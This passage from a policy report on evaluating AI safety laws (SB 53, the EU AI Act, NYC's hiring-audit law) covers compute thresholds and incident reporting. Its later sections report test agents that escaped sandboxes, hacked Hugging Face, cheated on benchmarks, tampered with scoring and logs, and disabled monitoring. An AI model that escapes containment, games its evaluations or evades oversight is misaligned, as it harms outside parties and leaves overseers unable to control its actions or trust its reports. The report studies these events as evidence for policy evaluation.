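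The other scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), has a more openly political purpose. It grades nine companies in six areas and aims to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards." Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers assigned the July 2026 grades using 37 indicators and mostly public evidence. The institute also surveyed the companies, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond.

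No company scored above a C+ in the 2026 AI Safety Index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* lists scores of 2.66 out of 4 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, and F grades for DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. In the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the top three scored 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08, and DeepSeek and xAI each received a D.

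SB 53 took effect between these two editions, but the unchanged scores at the top and the decline at the bottom are poor evidence that the law was ineffective. The number of indicators rose from 35 to 37, and the reviewers may have expected more from companies whose models had become more powerful. Most of the grade also concerns things that SB 53 does not regulate. In the 2025 edition, only 4 of the 35 indicators belonged to the area called "safety frameworks", while 7 covered current harms. A company's grade, whether an F or a C+, is therefore not evidence of whether it complied with SB 53.

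An evaluator can still use the evidence behind both scorecards. The best approach is to ignore the totals, keep the indicators that match a specific legal duty, and apply them only to companies the law covers.

### The enforcement record in 2026

Official findings would be better evidence than scorecards, but few exist. California has sued OpenAI, but an earlier complaint by a private group better shows how hard it is to check whether a developer kept a promise.

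On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards each risk level requires. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but was taking precautions such as automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

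The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out other safeguards that its framework required. These were meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so if the group was right, OpenAI probably broke the law about five weeks after it took effect.

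OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only when a model had both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model.

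The argument is about what the framework required and how autonomously the model could work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework's wording did not look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its internal experts' judgement to assess the model, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

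Outsiders could make progress on the first part. An evaluator could give the framework's pre-release text to several readers who had not heard of the dispute and ask which safeguards a model with high cyber risk but little autonomy would need. If nearly all of them said it needed the extra safeguards, OpenAI's defence would look weak. If they split, the defence would look stronger, but the framework would be too ambiguous on this point to hold the company to it. The second part depends on test results and internal discussions that only OpenAI has access to, unless the state obtains them.

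An evaluator should also consider whether OpenAI's statement triggered the legal duty to publish and justify material changes within 30 days. The duty might apply if the statement narrowed the framework's promise, but would not if it only explained what the framework had always meant.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. An evaluator should therefore log the case as a disputed allegation rather than a violation, and should not treat the lack of an announced investigation as a sign that OpenAI was cleared.

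This silence matters more under SB 53 than under many other laws. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that private parties cannot sue over a developer's failure to comply, although employees can sue over retaliation. If the Attorney General decides not to act on a complaint, the public may never learn why, and no court will rule on it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law and predicted that third-party audit requirements could return under the next governor. Audits would give evaluators evidence about developers who have not been the subject of a complaint.

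Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine a developer for giving incorrect or misleading information.

Evaluators should be careful not to count the Commission's information requests as violations, because a developer may answer a request satisfactorily. The act does not require the Commission to publish its requests, so a short public list could mean that it made few requests or that it made them privately. A useful log would list requests, model evaluations, orders to make changes, and fines separately, and would note whether the developer changed a document or a safeguard afterwards. A request that leads a developer to fix a problem may achieve more than a fine, but a count of penalties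 would not include it.

### A warning from New York City

An evaluator may learn little when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, as New York City's Local Law 144 shows. Since July 2023, the law has required employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an annual independent audit for racial and gender bias. They must also post the results online and tell candidates that they use the tool.

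*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and elsewhere, tested whether a job seeker could find these documents. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list based mainly on companies that had hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students recorded anything that might count, and the researchers removed the false matches. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, also wrote to employers to ask whether the team had missed anything, which produced 26 replies and two more audits.

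The team found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates in total. Fourteen of the audits were from the 267 employers with open jobs in the city.

The data can't show whether this was mass disobedience, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight each gave the scores. Outsiders cannot see that weight, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer's view of it.

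A missing audit therefore has many possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or hidden an audit with a bad result. The researchers could count employers that complied but not employers that didn't, a situation they call "null compliance."

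The compliance rate depends on how many employers used covered tools, which nobody knows. The team found posted audits from 14 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city. If all 267 used covered tools, the compliance rate was about 5 per cent. If half did, it was about 10 per cent, and if only those 14 did, it was 100 per cent.

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One explained that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City because of the law. Someone checking its website could not have distinguished this from a violation.

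The audits that employers did post may also be unrepresentative. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Employers had good reason to withhold a bad result, because posting it could invite a discrimination case that would cost far more than the city's fines.

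Posted audits were also hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a study of AI auditing, notes that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to examine a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Finding an audit on a website therefore confirms that it was filed, but not that its findings are true.

SB 53 gives companies less room to decide whether it covers them, because coverage depends on compute and revenue rather than on how managers use a score. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their compute, and it creates no public list of covered companies. The Brookings article that estimated how many companies fall under the heavier duties also said that no existing model had reached the threshold, which is no longer true. The lack of a public list hardly matters for the largest developers, since OpenAI, for example, speaks of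 its compliance with SB 53 as a matter of course. But if a company near the threshold has no published framework, that could mean either that it broke the law or that the law never applied to it. New York's registration duty should help from 2027, though it will reveal only the companies that register.

The duty to report incidents leaves more to the developer's judgement. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, notes that SB 53 does not define "discover", the event that starts the reporting deadline. A missing incident report is therefore as hard to interpret as an employer's missing audit.

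Regulators can miss potential problems in the documents they review. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems.

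The department relied mainly on complaints, but the Comptroller found that many never reached it. Auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools, and operators sent 75 per cent of them to the wrong place. If real complaints were misrouted as often, only about one in four reached the department. The Comptroller also found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

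The Comptroller repeated the department's work and tested its complaint line, and found that the department's records gave a misleading picture of almost full compliance and almost no complaints. California's State Auditor could do something similar for SB 53. It could rescore documents that officials had already reviewed, and arrange with Cal OES to send clearly marked test submissions to see whether they reach someone who can assess them.

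## Checking compute reports and the effects of a compute threshold

An auditor who rescored every safety framework in California could still miss a developer that wrongly decided the law did not cover it. Evaluators therefore also need to know whether the compute threshold catches the most capable models, whether developers calculate their compute correctly, and whether any of them train smaller models to stay below the threshold. The US federal government began collecting compute information in 2024, but evaluators cannot answer any of these questions from the public record of that effort.

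### The record of Executive Order 14110

The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports on training, security and red-team tests from companies developing or intending to develop very large models. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries that matter for defence.

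On 26 January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2024). Little else is public about what the government received. The notice doesn't include compute figures or the number of companies that answered, and the act keeps the answers confidential unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Nearly eight months after the survey, the bureau still put the number of companies above its thresholds at "between zero and 15". It may have chosen a wide range to protect confidentiality. If it didn't know the number, the survey had failed to establish even how many companies exceeded the thresholds.

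The reporting rule the bureau proposed in September 2024 would have produced better evidence. Each quarter, a company would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it had under way or planned within six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. If a company that had once reported went silent, officials could therefore have treated the silence as a violation, which nobody could do with the missing audits in New York City.

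The cluster reports would also have helped officials check the model reports. The proposed reporting threshold for a cluster was a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 each. A cluster at that threshold can perform at most 8.6 × 10^24 operations a day. If its owner had kept it busy for three months and reported no run above 10^26 operations, officials would have had good reason to ask what the cluster had been used for.

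The bureau expected the survey to take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if all 15 had to answer. It called the information "vital" to ensuring that the technology was safe and reliable. Nobody can test that claim from public records. The quarterly rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so no quarterly report fell due. The revocation did not repeal the Defense Production Act, and the bureau presumably kept the answers it had. An evaluator with access to them could at least check how many were complete and whether any official used them.

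### Calculating training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to calculate compute. A developer can start from its hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Chips fall well short of the peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Estimation*, a guide to the AI model database of the research institute Epoch AI, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent.

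The other method is the rule of thumb of six times the parameters times the training tokens.

Here is an invented example. A developer runs 30,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of it:

30,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 9.3 × 10^25

If the model has 500 billion parameters and the developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the second method gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25. The two results nearly agree, so a large mistake in either is less likely.

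Both results are only slightly below California's threshold. The first would be about 1.2 × 10^26, above the threshold, if utilisation were 50 per cent, and 7 × 10^25 if it were 30 per cent. An outsider who knew everything about the hardware except its utilisation could not tell whether SB 53 covered the model.

Other mistakes cause larger errors. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts, and Epoch AI counts only the active ones. If the 500 billion parameters in the example were the active part of a 2-trillion-parameter model, someone who used all 2 trillion would get 3.6 × 10^26, four times too much. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. Many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an outsider who assumes the wrong format can be off by a factor of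 two.

Electricity use provides a separate check on the hardware figures. To estimate a site's power draw, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of the chips by 1.82 to account for other server components, then by 1.08 for cooling and other losses. An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, so 30,000 of them would need about 41 megawatts. If the site drew 120 megawatts throughout the 90 days, an inspector should ask what used the other 79 megawatts.

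### Which operations count

SB 53 counts later training stages along with the original run, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) confirms, but it says little more about how to count. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and its guidelines give examples:

| Activity | EU guidance | SB 53 |
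|---|---|---|
| Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and red-teaming | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research that only teaches the staff something | Does not count | Not mentioned |
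| Training a larger model whose outputs then train this one (distillation) | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate private training data. It could honestly report a total of 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU guidance and 8 × 10^25 under a narrow reading of SB 53. An evaluator has to recalculate the totals on the same basis before comparing reports from the EU and California.

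The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used nearly 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The developer is expected to document its assumptions, and an evaluator with access to them should check whether they all bias the estimate in the same direction. Low guesses at every step would be suspicious, even though a single low guess about utilisation would not be.

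It is not always clear what counts as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should count the same work twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. They also ask what should happen if models keep learning after release, since all the compute used to run them might then count as training. They use these problems to argue that laws should cover large companies instead of large models. They concede that the questions can be answered, but worry that different states will answer them differently.

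### How far outside estimates can be wrong

Epoch AI attaches a confidence rating to each entry in its database. It expects the true value to be within a factor of 3 of the estimate for 90% of "confident" entries, a factor of 10 for 90% of "likely" entries, and a factor of 31 for 90% of "speculative" entries. For a model estimated at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the "confident" range runs from about 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, which includes California's threshold. The "likely" range also includes the EU's threshold.

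When a developer publishes almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off how much compute a given score would normally take. To test the method, it hid the known figures for several models and tried to recover them. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

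These estimates can show whether a model is far above or far below a threshold. For a model near the threshold, an evaluator of SB 53 would need the developer's own records, either from the company or through a state investigation.

### Does the threshold catch the right models?

Epoch AI's detailed list from mid-2025 contains 33 models that Epoch AI believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It also includes 22 models that Epoch AI thinks are probably below that threshold but can't rule out. Only two models have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI gives no figure for several of the strongest models of that time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and judges only that they probably exceed 10^25 FLOP.

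In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Models had become much more capable since Grok 4's release. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Grok 4 scored 147.4 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5. Developers may have trained newer models with more compute without disclosing the figures, or they may have improved their models in other ways. The public data cannot distinguish between these explanations, so nobody outside the companies can say with confidence which of the best models of 2026 were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

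The largest training run doesn't necessarily produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it did not perform markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above Grok 4.

To test coverage, an evaluator should list the ten most capable models on a given date and note which ones the threshold misses. A likely example from Ball and Ramakrishnan is OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding but probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The evaluator should also list all the models above the threshold and note which ones are far behind the frontier. GPT-4, from March 2023, is above the EU threshold with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but it scores about 36 points below Claude Fable 5.

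Epoch AI derived some compute estimates from benchmark scores, and it warns against using them to study how compute relates to those scores. Likewise, if an evaluator estimates models' compute from their capability and then finds that capable models have high compute, the result is circular.

Evaluators also need to count companies and models separately, because a law could cover every leading company and still miss some of their riskiest products. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it begins training a model that uses more than 10^26 operations, but the company's models below that threshold are not frontier models.

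The number of models above a fixed compute threshold is expected to grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Counts differ partly because people treat variants of a model differently. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3.

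A fixed threshold that covered only the frontier in 2025 could therefore cover a large part of the industry by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also examines thresholds that move with the largest training run. For example, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the figure for Grok 4. But regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, and SB 53 does not require developers to disclose it.

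### Looking for avoidance

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers may have an incentive to keep models just below a threshold. Economists look for such avoidance by measuring bunching, an unusual cluster of cases just below a legal threshold. They use cases further from the threshold, on both sides, to estimate how many would fall near it if it did not exist, then compare that estimate with the actual count.

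In another invented example, an evaluator expects 6 models between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, based on the general pattern, but finds 10. If developers choose their training runs independently, chance alone would produce 10 or more about 8 per cent of the time (using the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of this kind), so the excess is weak evidence of avoidance. The expected number is also only an estimate. If it should have been 7, the probability of finding 10 or more by chance rises to about 17 per cent.

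A shortage of models just above the threshold would strengthen the evidence that developers are keeping models below it, because those models would otherwise have been above it. Suppose the evaluator also expected 6 models between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 and found only 2. Chance would produce 2 or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. If the counts below and above the threshold are independent, chance would produce both results about 0.5 per cent of the time.

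With ten times as many models, an evaluator who expected 60 and found 100 could rule out chance almost completely. But there may not be that many models near the threshold for years, and the models that exist are not fully independent. If one company trains three similar models on the same budget, they can account for most of the excess in a small sample.

Errors in the compute estimates can hide real avoidance. Suppose that half of an outsider's estimates are correct, a quarter are twice the true figure and a quarter are half of it. If the ranges further from the line each hold 6 models, the outsider would on average see this:

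| Training compute (FLOP) | Expected without avoidance | True count | Count from outside estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The excess below the line shrinks from 4 to 1, and so does the shortage above it.

Errors that all go in the same direction can also create a false pattern. Suppose four developers each use 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and an outsider assumes a number format that makes their chips seem half as fast. The outsider would estimate 8 × 10^25 operations for all four models, just below a 10^26 threshold. A single assumption can also move a model across a threshold. Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 model took 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 operations by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10^25 instead, because the model outperformed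 an earlier one that had used that much.

The shift towards reinforcement learning causes a similar problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that training after the initial stage once took about 1 per cent of a model's compute, but that industry observers put it at 10 to 20 per cent by mid-2025. If an outsider counts only the initial stage and gets 9 × 10^25, but the later stages took 15 per cent of the total, the true figure is about 1.06 × 10^26. The model is above the threshold, but it looks as if the developer stopped just below it. Models could also cluster below the threshold for purely technical reasons, for example if developers stop enlarging the initial stage because reinforcement learning improves models more per dollar.

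A developer could also avoid the law by staying far below the threshold, where a bunching test would not find it. It could train a much smaller model and let it use more compute when answering questions, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the thresholds don't count this inference compute. He suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in one design might take only 10^24 in a design that uses more inference, though his figures are illustrative, not experimental.

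An evaluator can rule out some false patterns by running the same test at thresholds or dates where no law applied. If models also cluster below an arbitrary line such as 3 × 10^25, or clustered below 10^26 before that figure entered American policy in October 2023, the law probably isn't the cause. Internal plans would be more convincing. A document showing that a company cut a planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 to avoid SB 53 would establish the law's effect on that model.

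An evaluator can also consider which companies would gain from staying below a threshold. The leading developers have little reason to avoid California's fairly light duties, since they already publish safety frameworks and training with less compute would set them back in the competition to build the strongest model. A smaller company near the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold has more reason to stay below it. The EU also has a second threshold, for companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, an evaluator would look for modifications that used just under 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

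### What companies did at other thresholds

The best-known example of bunching comes from French labour law, under which firms with 50 or more employees have extra duties, such as setting up a works council. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found an excess of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. But Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found that the cluster was much weaker in payroll records than in tax declarations. Some firms had apparently adjusted their reported headcount without changing how many people they employed.

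Thresholds in pollution reporting have produced misleading patterns, and a compute threshold could do the same. A cluster of reported figures just below 10^25 FLOP might mean that developers trained smaller models, or that they used the 30 per cent margin to report smaller numbers. The evaluator would need electricity or hardware records to find out which.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 introduced a costly requirement for companies to have an outside auditor examine their internal financial controls. Companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million received repeated delays and then a permanent exemption. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), by Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, found signs that some companies stayed small to keep the exemption. They invested less and paid more cash to shareholders than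 comparable companies, and some reduced the number of shares that outsiders held.

A company can reduce its size under the law by reducing the shares held by outsiders, without shrinking its business. AI developers have similar options. Under the EU guidance, for example, a developer could publish its synthetic data and leave the compute used to generate it out of the total. An evaluator who sees a model's official compute fall should check whether the developer changed the training or only changed which compute it counted.

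Both precedents concern company size, so they also bear on Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative, which would cover companies that spend more than a set amount each year on research or compute. That would remove the incentive to shrink a particular model, but companies could still hold down or reclassify their spending. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold already creates a similar incentive. Very few AI developers will be near that threshold, whereas France had thousands of firms near its own. An evaluator would therefore learn more by reading the accounts of a developer that reports $480 million in revenue, to see whether it has delayed sales or left out an affiliate's revenue.

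## Measuring incidents when the rule changes what gets reported

Under a reporting law, the number of safety incidents that covered developers report can mislead evaluators. Lawmakers want the law to produce more reports, so the number can rise even while incidents become rarer. Self-reported pollution data have the same weakness.

A developer can report an incident only if it notices it, and it may keep quiet about some of the incidents it does notice. So:

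reports = incidents × detection rate × reporting rate

The detection rate is the share of incidents that the developer notices, and the reporting rate is the share of those that it reports.

Here is an invented example. In the year before a rule takes effect, AI models cause 100 incidents. Developers notice 20 per cent of them and report 30 per cent of what they notice:

100 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 reports

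The rule leads developers to contain their models better, watch them more closely and worry about the penalty for silence. In the following year:

60 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24 reports

Reports have quadrupled, although incidents have fallen by 40 per cent. Anyone who saw only the reports would think that the rule had failed.

An evaluator who knew the detection and reporting rates could divide 24 by 0.5 × 0.8 and recover the true figure of 60. But an error in the rates can change the conclusion. If developers noticed only 30 per cent of incidents in the second year, the same 24 reports would imply 100 incidents, and the rule would have prevented none. The evaluator can't determine the detection rate from the reports alone and needs separate evidence of it.

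A fall in reports is just as ambiguous, because developers may have become worse at noticing incidents. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later the company published research that found more capable models harder to supervise. If this continues, developers could detect a smaller share of incidents as models improve, and they would be most likely to miss those in which the model hid its actions well.

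### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet. The agents escaped, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

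Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was using, or to a similar one, CyberGym. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the benchmark answers.

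OpenAI also let in three outside investigators: two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The team examined wider activity involving about 1,200 agents.

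Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Its safety staff may therefore have noticed some signs without recognising them as an incident. An evaluator has to decide whether that counts as detection, and it is best to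 count it only if someone recorded the event and passed it on.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California officials, the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. It is clear why three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident did not apply, since they require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The attack was a serious loss of control, but there is no sign that it injured anyone or caused damage close to the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

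The fourth category, a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, is harder to rule out because it requires no injury. The agents' attempts to fool the scoring program and alter logs look like deception. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests meant to provoke deception may not apply. But the text at AGORA also requires the deception to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and whether cheating on a benchmark does so is open to dispute. The duty also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI says only that the main model involved is comparable in scale to another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is unclear whether the model meets that threshold.

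A CalMatters story republished by KPBS mentions only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm in its summary of what developers must report, which makes the exclusion look more clear-cut than it is. An evaluator should record that the state considered the attack outside the definition, but also that one category could arguably cover it.

The gap resulted partly from the late amendments that limited some categories to events that cause actual harm. Legislators made them to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The amendments spared developers from reporting minor events but also excluded near misses, which are the most useful events for a government that wants a warning before anyone is hurt.

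### The state's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under older, general laws. He claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people, and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about safety. He wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

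Bonta called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents." According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK points out that the larger figure counts losses of control that OpenAI disclosed, not successful attacks.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the incident, and the Associated Press reports that he pointed to its technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had broken out of test environments and got into three outside organisations,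 according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This gives some support to his point about other labs, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

An evaluator should keep these claims apart, because they rest on very different evidence:

| Claim | Basis | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Both companies' accounts; outside investigators' review of the agents' behaviour | Not in dispute |
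| OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs | OpenAI's own technical report | Admitted by the company |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | The state's account of what OpenAI told investigators | Alleged; the incidents need individual checking |
| OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents | The state's count | Alleged, but outsiders can compare it with OpenAI's publications |
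| OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June | The complaint | Alleged |
| OpenAI misled the public and created a nuisance | The state's legal argument | No court has ruled |

If the two totals are right and use the same definition, OpenAI had told the public about roughly a third of the incidents it knew of (27 out of 80, or 34 per cent). This reporting rate doesn't measure compliance with SB 53, because the law may not have required any of those reports. The totals also don't show what share of all incidents OpenAI detected. Bonta argues that the true extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about it, and his office said the known attacks might be only "the tip of the iceberg", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. His office has an interest in making the problem sound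 large, but even honest answers from OpenAI would leave out any incidents it failed to detect.

### What the case shows about the law

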